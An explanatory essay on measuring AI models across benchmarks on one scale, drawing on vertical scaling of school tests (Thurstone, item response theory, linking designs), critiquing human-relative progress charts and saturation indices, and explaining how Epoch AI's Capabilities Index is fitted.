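# Measuring weak and strong AI models on one scale, with lessons from the vertical scaling of school tests

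## How school tests put different grades on one scale

Vertical scaling puts pupils of different grades, who take different tests, on a single score scale. Testing agencies use it to follow a child's progress in reading or mathematics over several years. More recently, researchers have tried something very similar with AI models, combining results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one scale that runs from the weak models of several years ago to the strongest current ones.

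In both school testing and AI evaluation, the range of ability is too wide for one test. A third-grader and an eighth-grader cannot usefully sit the same mathematics test, because if the questions suit one, the other will get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. Harris, in *Practical Issues in Vertical Scaling*, gives the example of a school that wants its pupils to multiply three-digit numbers. The school would learn very little by testing this every year. It needs to know whether the younger children have learned their multiplication facts and can carry. The gap between AI models is even wider. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and so would its weaker predecessor GPT. On WinoGrande, an older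 benchmark of common-sense questions, OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right, as would a 2026 model. No one test separates GPT from GPT-2 and also separates the models of 2026 from each other.

Vertical scaling differs from equating, which is more familiar in testing. Equating corrects for unintended differences in difficulty between test forms that were built to one specification and meant to be equally hard. Tong and Kolen (2010), in *Scaling*, describe two pupils who each answer 20 of 30 questions correctly, in different years, on two forms of the same state test. If the first pupil's form was slightly easier, equating might give that pupil a scale score of 14 and the other a 15. After equating, scores from the two forms are interchangeable. Vertical scaling links tests that differ in difficulty on purpose, such as those for grades 3 and 4, and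 that usually differ in length, timing and content as well. For that reason, Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, holds that vertically scaled scores from different levels are comparable only in a weaker sense and are not interchangeable.

### From Binet's questions to item response theory

The idea dates back to 1905, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published an intelligence test in France with sets of questions for children aged 3 to 13. A child's result was the highest age whose questions the child could answer. They conceded that the test ranked children rather than truly measuring their intelligence, but they thought the ranking was good enough for practical use.

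In *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* (1925), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to turn a ranking into a scale. He used the results of 3,000 London schoolchildren on the Binet questions. His main assumption was that ability within each age group follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A question that half the seven-year-olds pass is then at the average ability of seven-year-olds, and harder questions are above it by a distance he could read from a table of the normal curve.

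Question 40 on the London list shows how he joined two ages. Of the seven-year-olds, 39.1% answered it correctly, which puts it 0.28 standard deviations above their average. Of the eight-year-olds, 68.2% did, which puts it 0.47 standard deviations below theirs. But it is one question, so both descriptions must pick out one point on the scale. If M is a group's average and σ its standard deviation, then

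M₇ + 0.28σ₇ = M₈ − 0.47σ₈.

Finding both the average and the spread of the older group takes more than one such equation, so Thurstone used many questions that the two ages shared. He plotted the questions' positions for one age against their positions for the other, and the slope and height of the resulting line gave the two missing numbers. He repeated this from each age to the next, up to 14. He reported correlations above 0.97 between the positions in every pair of neighbouring ages, which he took as support for the normal curves. He had to leave out any question that everyone or no one in one of the two groups had passed, because it could lie anywhere beyond the edge of that group's distribution.

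Modern vertical scales mostly rest on item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that give the chance of success on an item (a single question or task) from the ability of the test taker and the properties of the item. The two-parameter logistic model has the form

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its slope, also known as discrimination. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and when they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. With a slope of 1, a pupil one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a pupil one unit below it 27% of the time. With a slope of 2, those figures become 88% and 12%. A steep item therefore separates pupils near its difficulty sharply, but hardly separates pupils who are all far above it or all far below it. A three-parameter version also allows for lucky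 guesses.

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a simpler model in 1960, in which every item has a slope of 1. Because the slopes are equal, a pupil one unit above another has about 2.7 times the odds of success on every item, easy or hard, so the comparison between the two does not depend on which items they took. Equal slopes also mean that the number of correct answers contains all the information the test gives about a pupil's ability.

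Neither property holds when slopes vary. Suppose one item has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and another has difficulty 0.5 and slope 2. A pupil at −1 has a 27% chance of success on the first and 5% on the second, while a pupil at 2 has 88% on the first and 95% on the second, so which item is harder depends on the pupil. Two-parameter models still fit real answers better, and psychometricians have argued for decades about whether the better fit justifies losing these properties. Ho and colleagues chose the two-parameter formula for their AI scale, treating each benchmark as an item and an AI model's score on it as the chance of success.

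Researchers began using the Rasch model to build vertical scales in the 1970s and 1980s. Demand for vertical scales in the United States grew after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which required states to test reading and mathematics in every grade from 3 to 8. The law did not require a vertical scale, but several states, including Texas and Florida, considered using one to track pupils' growth.

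### Why zero and unit are conventions

Ability and difficulty enter the formula only as a difference, θ − b. If an agency adds 100 to every ability and every difficulty, the predicted chances of success don't change. They also don't change if it doubles every ability and difficulty and halves every slope. The data therefore can't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, so someone has to choose both.

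Thurstone put zero at the average of the youngest children in the London data, whose mean age was three and a half, and used their standard deviation as his unit. On that scale, the average seven-year-old was at 4.06 and the average eight-year-old at 4.88. More than ninety years later, Ho and colleagues also had to choose a zero and a unit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. All other values on their scale are relative to these. In the Rasch model, the common slope of 1 already fixes the unit, so only the zero has to be chosen.

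The zero point and unit of a vertical scale are arbitrary, so a score of 0 does not mean no ability, and a score of 4 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 2. Changing the zero point or unit does not change the ratio of one score difference to another. If the step from one grade to the next is half as large as the previous step, it will still be half as large on the new scale.

A scale can use any unit, but the unit must stay the same along the whole scale. Thurstone, in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, complained that the educational scales of the 1920s did not meet this requirement. Their makers measured difficulty in units based on the spread of scores within an age group, and that spread changed from one age to another.

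### Linking one grade to the next

To link tests is to put their results on one scale by means of something that they share. Tong and Kolen describe three ways for an agency to arrange this:

- In the common-item design each grade sits its own test, and neighbouring tests have a block of items in common.
- In the equivalent-groups design the agency divides the pupils of a grade at random and gives one half the test of an adjacent grade.
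- In the scaling-test design all grades sit one additional test that spans the whole range of content.

Most state programmes use common items, since the other two designs need a special testing session and give many children questions far from their level. The choice of common items is contentious. Some test makers object to giving younger pupils material they haven't been taught yet, but a block of only the lower grade's material represents the upper grade poorly.

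Suppose an agency wants to link its grade 3 and grade 4 tests, which have three items in common. It has fitted the Rasch model to each test separately, setting zero at the ability of the average pupil in that grade.

| Common item | Difficulty on the grade 3 scale | Difficulty on the grade 4 scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
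| Mean | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |

The same items look easier on the grade 4 scale because its zero represents a more able child. The linking constant is the items' mean difficulty on the lower grade's scale minus their mean difficulty on the upper grade's scale, or 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8. The agency adds this constant to every grade 4 result, so a grade 4 pupil at 0.4 on the grade 4 scale is at 1.2 on the grade 3 scale. The pupil's predicted chance of success on item B is 71% on both scales, since 0.4 − (−0.5) and 1.2 − 0.3 both equal 0.9.

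The differences vary more with real items. If the three differences had been 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, the constant would still have been 0.8, but dropping item A would have raised it to 0.95.

The agency links higher grades in a chain. To place grade 5 on the grade 3 scale, it links grade 5 to grade 4 and grade 4 to grade 3, then adds the two constants. This method is called separate calibration. In joint calibration, which psychometricians usually call "concurrent", one computer run fits all grades at once, and the common items put them on the same scale without linking constants. The AI scale of Ho and colleagues uses joint calibration.

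In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, a tutorial for a statistical software package, Briggs compares the two methods on simulated pupils whose true abilities are known. Grades 3 to 6 had 1,000 pupils each and 20-item tests, and the tests for adjacent grades shared ten items. The true gains from grade to grade were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The chain gave estimates of 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40, and joint calibration gave 0.81, 0.57 and 0.40. These conditions were favourable, since the simulated answers followed the Rasch model and every test matched its grade. In the research that Tong and Kolen review, joint calibration gives more stable links when the model holds, but separate calibration tends to be more accurate when it does not.

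Moses repeats two descriptions of vertical scales from the older literature, a "folding ruler" and a "ruler that bends". Six weaknesses stand behind such remarks:

- The overlap between neighbouring tests, meaning the items or test takers that they share, may be too thin to carry the link.
- Every test has a floor and a ceiling, ranges of ability in which nearly everyone gets the same lowest or highest score.
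- The mix of skills may change on the way up, say from arithmetic to algebra, and this construct shift leaves the two ends of the scale measuring different things.
- Scores may spread less and less toward the top, which psychometricians call scale shrinkage.
- A scale may lack the interval property, so that equal differences in score do not stand for equal differences in ability.
- Each link carries linking error, because other common items would have given a somewhat different constant, and the errors can build up along a chain.

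### How AI models differ from pupils

The same formulas can be applied to AI models. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) matches testing terms to AI terms one by one, with the model as the test taker and the benchmark question as the item. It also lists differences between testing children and testing models, some of which affect how far a vertical scale for AI can be trusted.

A stored AI model does not change, so researchers can run it on tests written years later. Pupils grow up, so an agency that writes a new test cannot give it to last decade's third-graders as they were then. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison by the company Hugging Face, comes close to a scaling test for all grades. Truong and Koyejo use its results for 4,416 models, submitted between 2022 and 2025, on the same 21,176 questions. Researchers can therefore link AI benchmarks through common models,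 while schools mostly rely on common items. However, outsiders cannot test a model that its developer has withdrawn and never offered for download, and a very weak model that scores zero on a new benchmark adds almost nothing to the link.

Other differences make linking harder for AI than for school tests. One is that few models have results on enough benchmarks to be useful. Ho and colleagues had 179 after dropping every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, while Thurstone had data on 3,000 children.

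Models are also related to one another, because developers train them on overlapping text and often build one from another. IRT, however, assumes that once ability and difficulty are known, one test taker's answers give no further information about another's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Some of this agreement would also appear among pupils, since a tempting wrong answer attracts many people.

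A similar caution applies to *Hidden Clones* (2026), which estimates that 17 models that process images and text carry the statistical weight of fewer than three independent models. That estimate uses plain correlations between right and wrong answers, which arise whenever some questions are harder than others, and an IRT model already accounts for those differences in difficulty. Better evidence is that the correlation averaged 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 between families. Yet *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family difference when small models estimated unknown quantities, although their errors fell on the same items and in the same direction. So the similarity seems to extend well beyond models from one developer, and a hundred models probably give less information about an item's difficulty than a hundred pupils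 would.

An education ministry can test a random sample of third-graders and estimate the average score for all third-graders. Truong and Koyejo call the "population" of AI models arbitrary, because it consists of whatever models researchers chose to evaluate. Thurstone built his zero and unit from averages and standard deviations, but over a list of AI models these would shift whenever someone added a dozen small models. Tying the scale to a benchmark avoids that problem for the zero and the unit. The difficulties of all the other benchmarks are still estimated from the same list of models, and the estimates are independent of which models are on it only as far as the IRT model holds.

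## Charts of benchmark scores relative to human performance

The best-known charts of AI progress show one line per benchmark and a horizontal line for human performance, and they use no item response theory. Each benchmark's line starts below the human one and climbs toward or past it as models improve. Such a chart can look like an informal vertical scale, because it puts handwriting recognition in the 1990s and computer programming in the 2020s on one axis.

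### The formula and its history

The version of this chart that became widely known appears in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). Kiela and colleagues wanted to show that fixed benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Models once took decades to pass estimates of human performance on a test, but by 2021 they often took only a few years. GLUE, a set of language tasks released in 2018, saturated within a year, meaning that it no longer separated the best models from each other. Kiela and colleagues proposed a website where people keep writing new questions that fool the current model but not another person.

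Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in 2023, in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, and gave its formula:

position = (X − H) / |S − H|.

Here X is the score to plot, H is the human score, and S is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Suppose S is 40, H is 90, and the best model now scores 80. Its position on the chart is (80 − 90) / |40 − 90| = −10/50 = −0.2. S falls at −1 and H at 0, so −0.2 means that models have closed four fifths of the original gap.

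Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* presents the same data on a scale from −100 to 0. It covers twelve benchmarks and ends in 2023, so it misses the last three years of progress. It also labels the lines with abilities instead of benchmark names. For example, HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, is labeled "predictive reasoning".

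Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, has a more current chart. The chart covers eleven benchmarks, with data up to 2025. It uses a different formula, which divides each year's best score by the human score and leaves out the benchmark's first score. A value of 105% means that the best model scored 5% higher than people did. The table applies both formulas to two invented benchmarks.

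| Benchmark | First score | Human score | Score now | Position, Kiela and colleagues | Position, Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 90 | 80 | −0.2 | 89% |
| B | 80 | 90 | 88 | −0.2 | 98% |

On the first chart, models are equally close to human performance on A and B. On the second, they have almost reached it on B but are further below it on A. The second formula also gives a different picture when mistakes are counted instead of successes. On benchmark A, the model gets 89% of the human score but makes twice as many mistakes as people do, 20 per hundred answers against 10. The first formula gives four fifths either way, since the gap in mistakes has also shrunk from 50 to 10.

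Percentages of a human score are easy to mistake for percentages of tasks solved. According to Stanford HAI, performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. But the same chapter gives raw scores of about 76% and 77% for two leading models of late 2025, so "close to 100%" seems to mean close to the human baseline, with almost a quarter of the tasks still unsolved.

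### Why the lines do not form a vertical scale

A vertical scale needs the same unit along its whole length. In the chart by Kiela and colleagues, each line has its own unit, the gap between the first score and the human score. That gap is 50 points on benchmark A and 10 on benchmark B, so a gain of one percentage point raises the line for A by 0.02 and the line for B by 0.1. A line can therefore be steep only because the first models were already close to human performance.

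The unit also depends on which models the benchmark's makers happened to try first. If they had started with a better model that scored 60 on A, today's score of 80 would be at −0.33 instead of −0.2, even though the test and today's models would be the same.

The charts also have no counterpart to the common items that link school tests, so nothing links one benchmark's line to another's. The same AI model may well have taken several of the benchmarks, and statistical stitching uses this overlap, but the charts plot each benchmark's best scores separately. A higher line for a reading test than for a mathematics test therefore does not show that the reading test is easier or that models read better than they calculate.

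The human line is at the same height for every benchmark, but it does not link their scales, because each benchmark's makers recruited their own test-takers and combined the answers in their own way. It could serve as a link if the same people had taken all the tests.

### Who the humans were

The human score for SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports that they earned $23.75 an hour on average and practised on up to 30 examples. Those who did at least as well as the median worker in practice could go on to the real questions. Five of them answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human answer.

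Using a majority vote as the human baseline can greatly change a model's position on the chart. Suppose each worker answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of five workers is then right 94% of the time. If the first model scored 40% and the best model now scores 80%, the chart puts the best model exactly at human level when the baseline is one worker, but at −0.26 when it is a vote of five. Real workers' mistakes are correlated, so the true difference is smaller.

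At the other extreme is *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments in AI research. *TasteVal* recruited 24 specialists who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each one to study the task's field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two specialists attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Taking the best attempt raises this baseline above the level of a typical specialist. It is a much higher standard than a crowdworker's answer after 30 practice examples, but a chart of scores relative to human performance would put both at zero.

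Reviews of human baselines have been critical. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that claims of superhuman performance in language understanding lacked adequate grounds. It called for better training and pay for participants, and for publishing each participant's answers so that others can calculate the gap between the best and worst. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), citing Wei and colleagues, describes human baselines as "often unavailable or inconsistently measured".

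Another difficulty is that different kinds of people take different tests. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, a LessWrong forum post, describes an attempt to place people and AI models in one statistical index. In its data, people without special skills had mostly taken benchmarks that are easy for humans. The statistical model did not give a single answer without extra assumptions, including a fixed ordering of the human groups.

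Developers could at least explain what the human line on a chart means. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to state how many people took part and how their test differed from the AI model's. It also calls for them to justify comparing different kinds of summary, such as a best human score and a model's average. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

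### Which benchmarks get a line

The impression a chart gives also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Most of the eleven lines in Stanford HAI's chart have reached the human baseline or come near it. The same chapter covers ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model scored 50.1% and people scored 90.1%. If ClockBench were on the chart, its line would stand at 56% of the human baseline. Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. The chart also omits FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects, though the chapter covers both.

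Even a chart with a few dozen lines shows only a small selection of benchmarks. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) gathered results for 1,688 benchmarks in image and language processing. Many approached saturation quickly, but others stalled, some for a long time before a sudden jump. A chart of famous benchmarks can easily leave out the stalled ones, since researchers have less reason to keep reporting results on them.

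Even a well-chosen line describes performance on one test, not the ability the test is named after. Kiela and colleagues gave an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models of the time scored above 90% on the two standard benchmarks, but no higher than 50% on new examples of the same task that people had written to fool earlier models.

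### How fast benchmarks saturate

Despite these faults, the charts rest on few assumptions. They require no model of ability or estimated slopes, and anyone can check the arithmetic. A new benchmark adds a line without changing the old ones, whereas in joint calibration new data can shift every estimate. The time between a benchmark's launch and its saturation can be calculated from two dates, without a human score.

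FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is a recent case. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to henry's (2026) report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave 6.3% that month. The gap is less than the value of one problem, which was about two points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* supply two later results, and the last three come from henry.

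| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | Revised |

The last score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised version. GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the test saturated a little over 14 months after launch.

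The test changed during those months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in November 2025 models were allowed to process and produce ten times as much text, because they kept reaching the limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 12 faulty problems were corrected and 7 removed in June 2026. The removals alone explain almost none of the rise, since three solved problems are 6% of the original 48 and 7% of the remaining 41. The corrections and the larger text limit may have helped later models more, but hardly enough to account for a rise of 90 points.

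OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the original 48 problems. This access could have inflated its models' scores, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved a smaller share of those 28 problems (25%) than of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld (55%).

Humanity's Last Exam has taken longer. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 in *Humanity's Last Exam* and reported a best score of 8%. Stanford HAI reported a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which may account for some of the gain.

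Whether a benchmark counts as saturated can depend on the test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, with a score of 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives 62.7% with the standard harness, the software through which a model takes the test. ARC Prize recorded both scores, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) explains. The higher one came from a different setup that used a "provider adapter".

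Akhtar and colleagues tried to define saturation without reference to people, partly because a benchmark can still separate models that have all passed the human score. They compare the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, saturation index = exp(−R²).

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. An index near 1 means the top five are too close to tell apart. Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. The share at or above 0.7 was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five years. This difference was not statistically significant.

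These figures depend heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test of 10,000 questions, the formula treats it as a test of 100 questions and gives an index of 0.78, or high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the index would be practically zero. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so five models clustered at 30% would count as saturation too.

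### Difficulty is the makers' choice

Models saturated GLUE in less than a year from 2018 and FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months from 2025. Time to saturation depends on a benchmark's difficulty as well as the speed of progress. The obvious explanation for the longer time is that Epoch AI set out to write far harder problems. In 2023, Contextual AI found that the lines on its chart were slightly less steep for newer benchmarks than for GLUE and SuperGLUE. It attributed this to harder tests and to a change in testing, because models were now given few or no worked examples.

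Benchmark makers also influence the starting score. On the Dynabench website, people look for questions that the current model gets wrong. A benchmark made only of such questions will give that model a very low starting score, however capable it is. Makers also cannot reliably judge how long their tests will last. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of Epoch's sample problems for decades.

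Epoch AI's next mathematics test shows how much scores depend on which problems are selected. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked the 68 problems he thought important and difficult from 652 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* calls this approach "highly subjective". Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on Tier 4, scored 3% on this test.

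The new test cannot sensibly go on a human-relative chart, because no person had solved any of the 68 problems when Bloom chose them, so the human score is 0. Kiela and colleagues' formula would put the first result at +1, already above the human line, and Stanford HAI's would divide by zero. For the older FrontierMath problems, Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) avoids this problem by plotting the raw percentage solved.

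## How benchmark scores are stitched into one index

Statistical stitching, unlike the human-relative charts, uses AI models tested on more than one benchmark to estimate, on one scale, how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Epoch AI publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and updates it as new results come in. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho and colleagues deliberately tried the simplest version. Google DeepMind funded that work, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as Epoch's own product, with public code.

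### How common models link two benchmarks

Applied to benchmarks, the two-parameter formula reads

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula's S-shaped curve fits Ho and colleagues' assumption that scores rise roughly in step with capability, except on benchmarks that are far too hard or far too easy for a model. The formula doesn't include release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone.

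The calculation is easier to follow in log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), which turn the curve into a straight line:

log-odds = α(C − D).

A score of 12% has log-odds of about −2, 50% has 0, 73% has 1 and 88% has 2. The table shows three invented models. WinoGrande is the reference benchmark, with difficulty 0 and slope 1.

| AI model | Score on WinoGrande | Score on benchmark B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
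| X | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Z | Not taken | 88% | 3 |

On WinoGrande, the log-odds of X and Y equal their capabilities, 1 and 2. On benchmark B, the log-odds rise from −2 for X to 0 for Y over the same one-unit step in capability, so B has a slope of 2. Y scores 50% on B, so B's difficulty equals Y's capability, 2. Z took only B, where its log-odds are 2. Dividing by the slope of 2 puts Z one unit above B's difficulty, at 3. Z's predicted score on WinoGrande is therefore 95%.

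The link needs at least two common models, because benchmark B has two unknowns. With only two, any error in their scores carries over into the estimate for Z. If Y had scored 45% on B instead of 50%, the estimate for Z would have been 3.2.

### Fitting 1,324 scores

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would hold 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. The benchmarks ranged from LAMBADA, a 2016 test of predicting the last word of a passage, to 2025 tests of coding and computer use.

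The fit estimates 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. The convention for WinoGrande fixes two of these, which leaves 253 unknowns, with about five scores for each. This is one reason to leave out models with three or fewer scores. A model with a single score adds one unknown and one observation, so it can't help compare benchmarks with each other.

No set of values reproduces all the scores exactly, so the index is fitted by least squares. The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared differences between actual and expected scores, which takes a few seconds. It also includes regularization, a penalty that grows with the squares of the estimated values. Without this penalty, a benchmark on which every model scored close to 0% could get an enormous difficulty, because any sufficiently high value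 would fit those scores about equally well.

Ho and colleagues repeated the fit with other reference benchmarks, and the estimates hardly changed. In a fit without a penalty, the choice of reference would affect only the scale's zero and unit. But the penalty depends on how large the numbers are, so a different reference can also change the results a little.

On the finished scale, GPT-4 (March 2023 version) has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65, with o3 and GPT-5 at their high reasoning settings. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. Harder benchmarks separate these two models much better, so most of the evidence for the distance between them must come from those benchmarks.

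### The change to a Bayesian fit in November 2026

The ECI at first used the same least-squares approach, with newer data and different units. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) announced the switch to a Bayesian model, citing better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Epoch AI's staff page *Alexander Barry* dates the report November 4, 2026, and lists Emilia Álvarez as co-author.

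A least-squares fit gives one best value for each unknown. A Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible values, weighted by how well they explain the data and by assumptions made beforehand, known as priors. In practice, the computer draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are compatible with the scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the procedure, which has four main steps:

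1. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 10% and 90%. The rule in the Rosetta Stone work counted scores of any size, including those near 0% or 100%, which say little about a model's capability. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores.
2. Epoch clips the scores to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, so a perfect score becomes 99.9%.
3. The computer fits the same S-shaped formula as before, but uses a beta distribution to describe how actual scores scatter around the expected ones. This distribution covers only values between 0 and 1 and cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, hence the clipping.
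4. Epoch stretches and shifts every draw so that the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, sit at 130 and 150. A model's ECI is its average over all the draws.

The third step changes how much each score counts. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation of the actual scores is

2σ√(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ is a noise level that the fit estimates separately for each benchmark. With σ at 10 percentage points, the scatter is 10 points around an expected score of 50% but only 4.4 points around 95%. A miss of 5 points therefore counts for more near the top or bottom of a benchmark than in the middle, whereas in least squares it counts the same everywhere. Noisy benchmarks also have less influence than they had before.

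The priors barely constrain capabilities and difficulties, but they pull each benchmark's slope toward a typical value. The fit uses all the benchmarks to estimate how much slopes typically vary, and a benchmark with few scores gets a slope closer to the typical one. This partly replaces the penalty in the older fit.

The clipping in the second step matters, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, 13 days after the change. In an invented example, a model scores 100% on a benchmark with a noise level of 10 points, and the fit compares a capability at which the expected score is 95% with one at which it is 90%. Clipping at 0.9999 instead of 0.999 would make this one result favour the higher capability 16 times more strongly. In least squares, this choice would make practically no difference, since the two clipped scores are less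 than a tenth of a percentage point apart.

The choice of reference models goes back to the launch of the index. In a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a member of the group specified the medium setting of GPT-5 for the value of 150 and said that the plan was to keep the convention as benchmarks were added. If C is a model's capability before rescaling, and S and G are those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, then

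ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − S) / (G − S).

The best models are now well beyond the upper reference point. In September 2026, Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, the highest at the time. On November 11, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch changed its fitting method between the two announcements, which may account for some of the 8-point difference.

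### What the slope of a benchmark means

Epoch AI illustrates slopes with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a predecessor of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, has one of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
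| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row is calculated from log-odds. A score of 20% has log-odds of −1.39 and a score of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so moving from 20% to 80% requires a rise of 2.77. Each ECI point adds 0.08 to the log-odds on WeirdML and 0.21 on ARC-AGI. Dividing 2.77 by these slopes gives 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

WeirdML is therefore useful from an ECI of about 128 to 163, and ARC-AGI only from about 139 to 152. At 130, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ECI, the curves predict 23% on WeirdML and 4% on ARC-AGI. At 166, they predict 84% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI.

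Within its narrow range, ARC-AGI locates a model more precisely than WeirdML does. Near the middle of each benchmark's curve, an error of 5 percentage points in a score corresponds to about 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML but only 1 on ARC-AGI.

### A whole benchmark in place of a question

In a school test, IRT uses students' answers to individual questions, while the ECI uses an AI model's average score on each benchmark. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, has about 16,000 questions, but each model's result enters the index as one number.

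A question's slope depends on how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones, but a benchmark's slope also depends on how widely its questions vary in difficulty. If every question in a benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1, a model with a capability of 3 will score 95%. If half the questions instead have difficulty −3 and the other half +3, the same model will score 75%, even though every question still has a slope of 1. So a shallow curve such as WeirdML's may simply reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

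The Rosetta Stone data include some scores that are not percentages of correct answers, such as the average progress that models made in a set of games and the average marks from a short-story contest. The formula treats 50% on such a measure the same as 50% of mathematics problems solved. Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that rate models by head-to-head comparison, such as WebDev Arena, because their results don't fall between 0 and 1.

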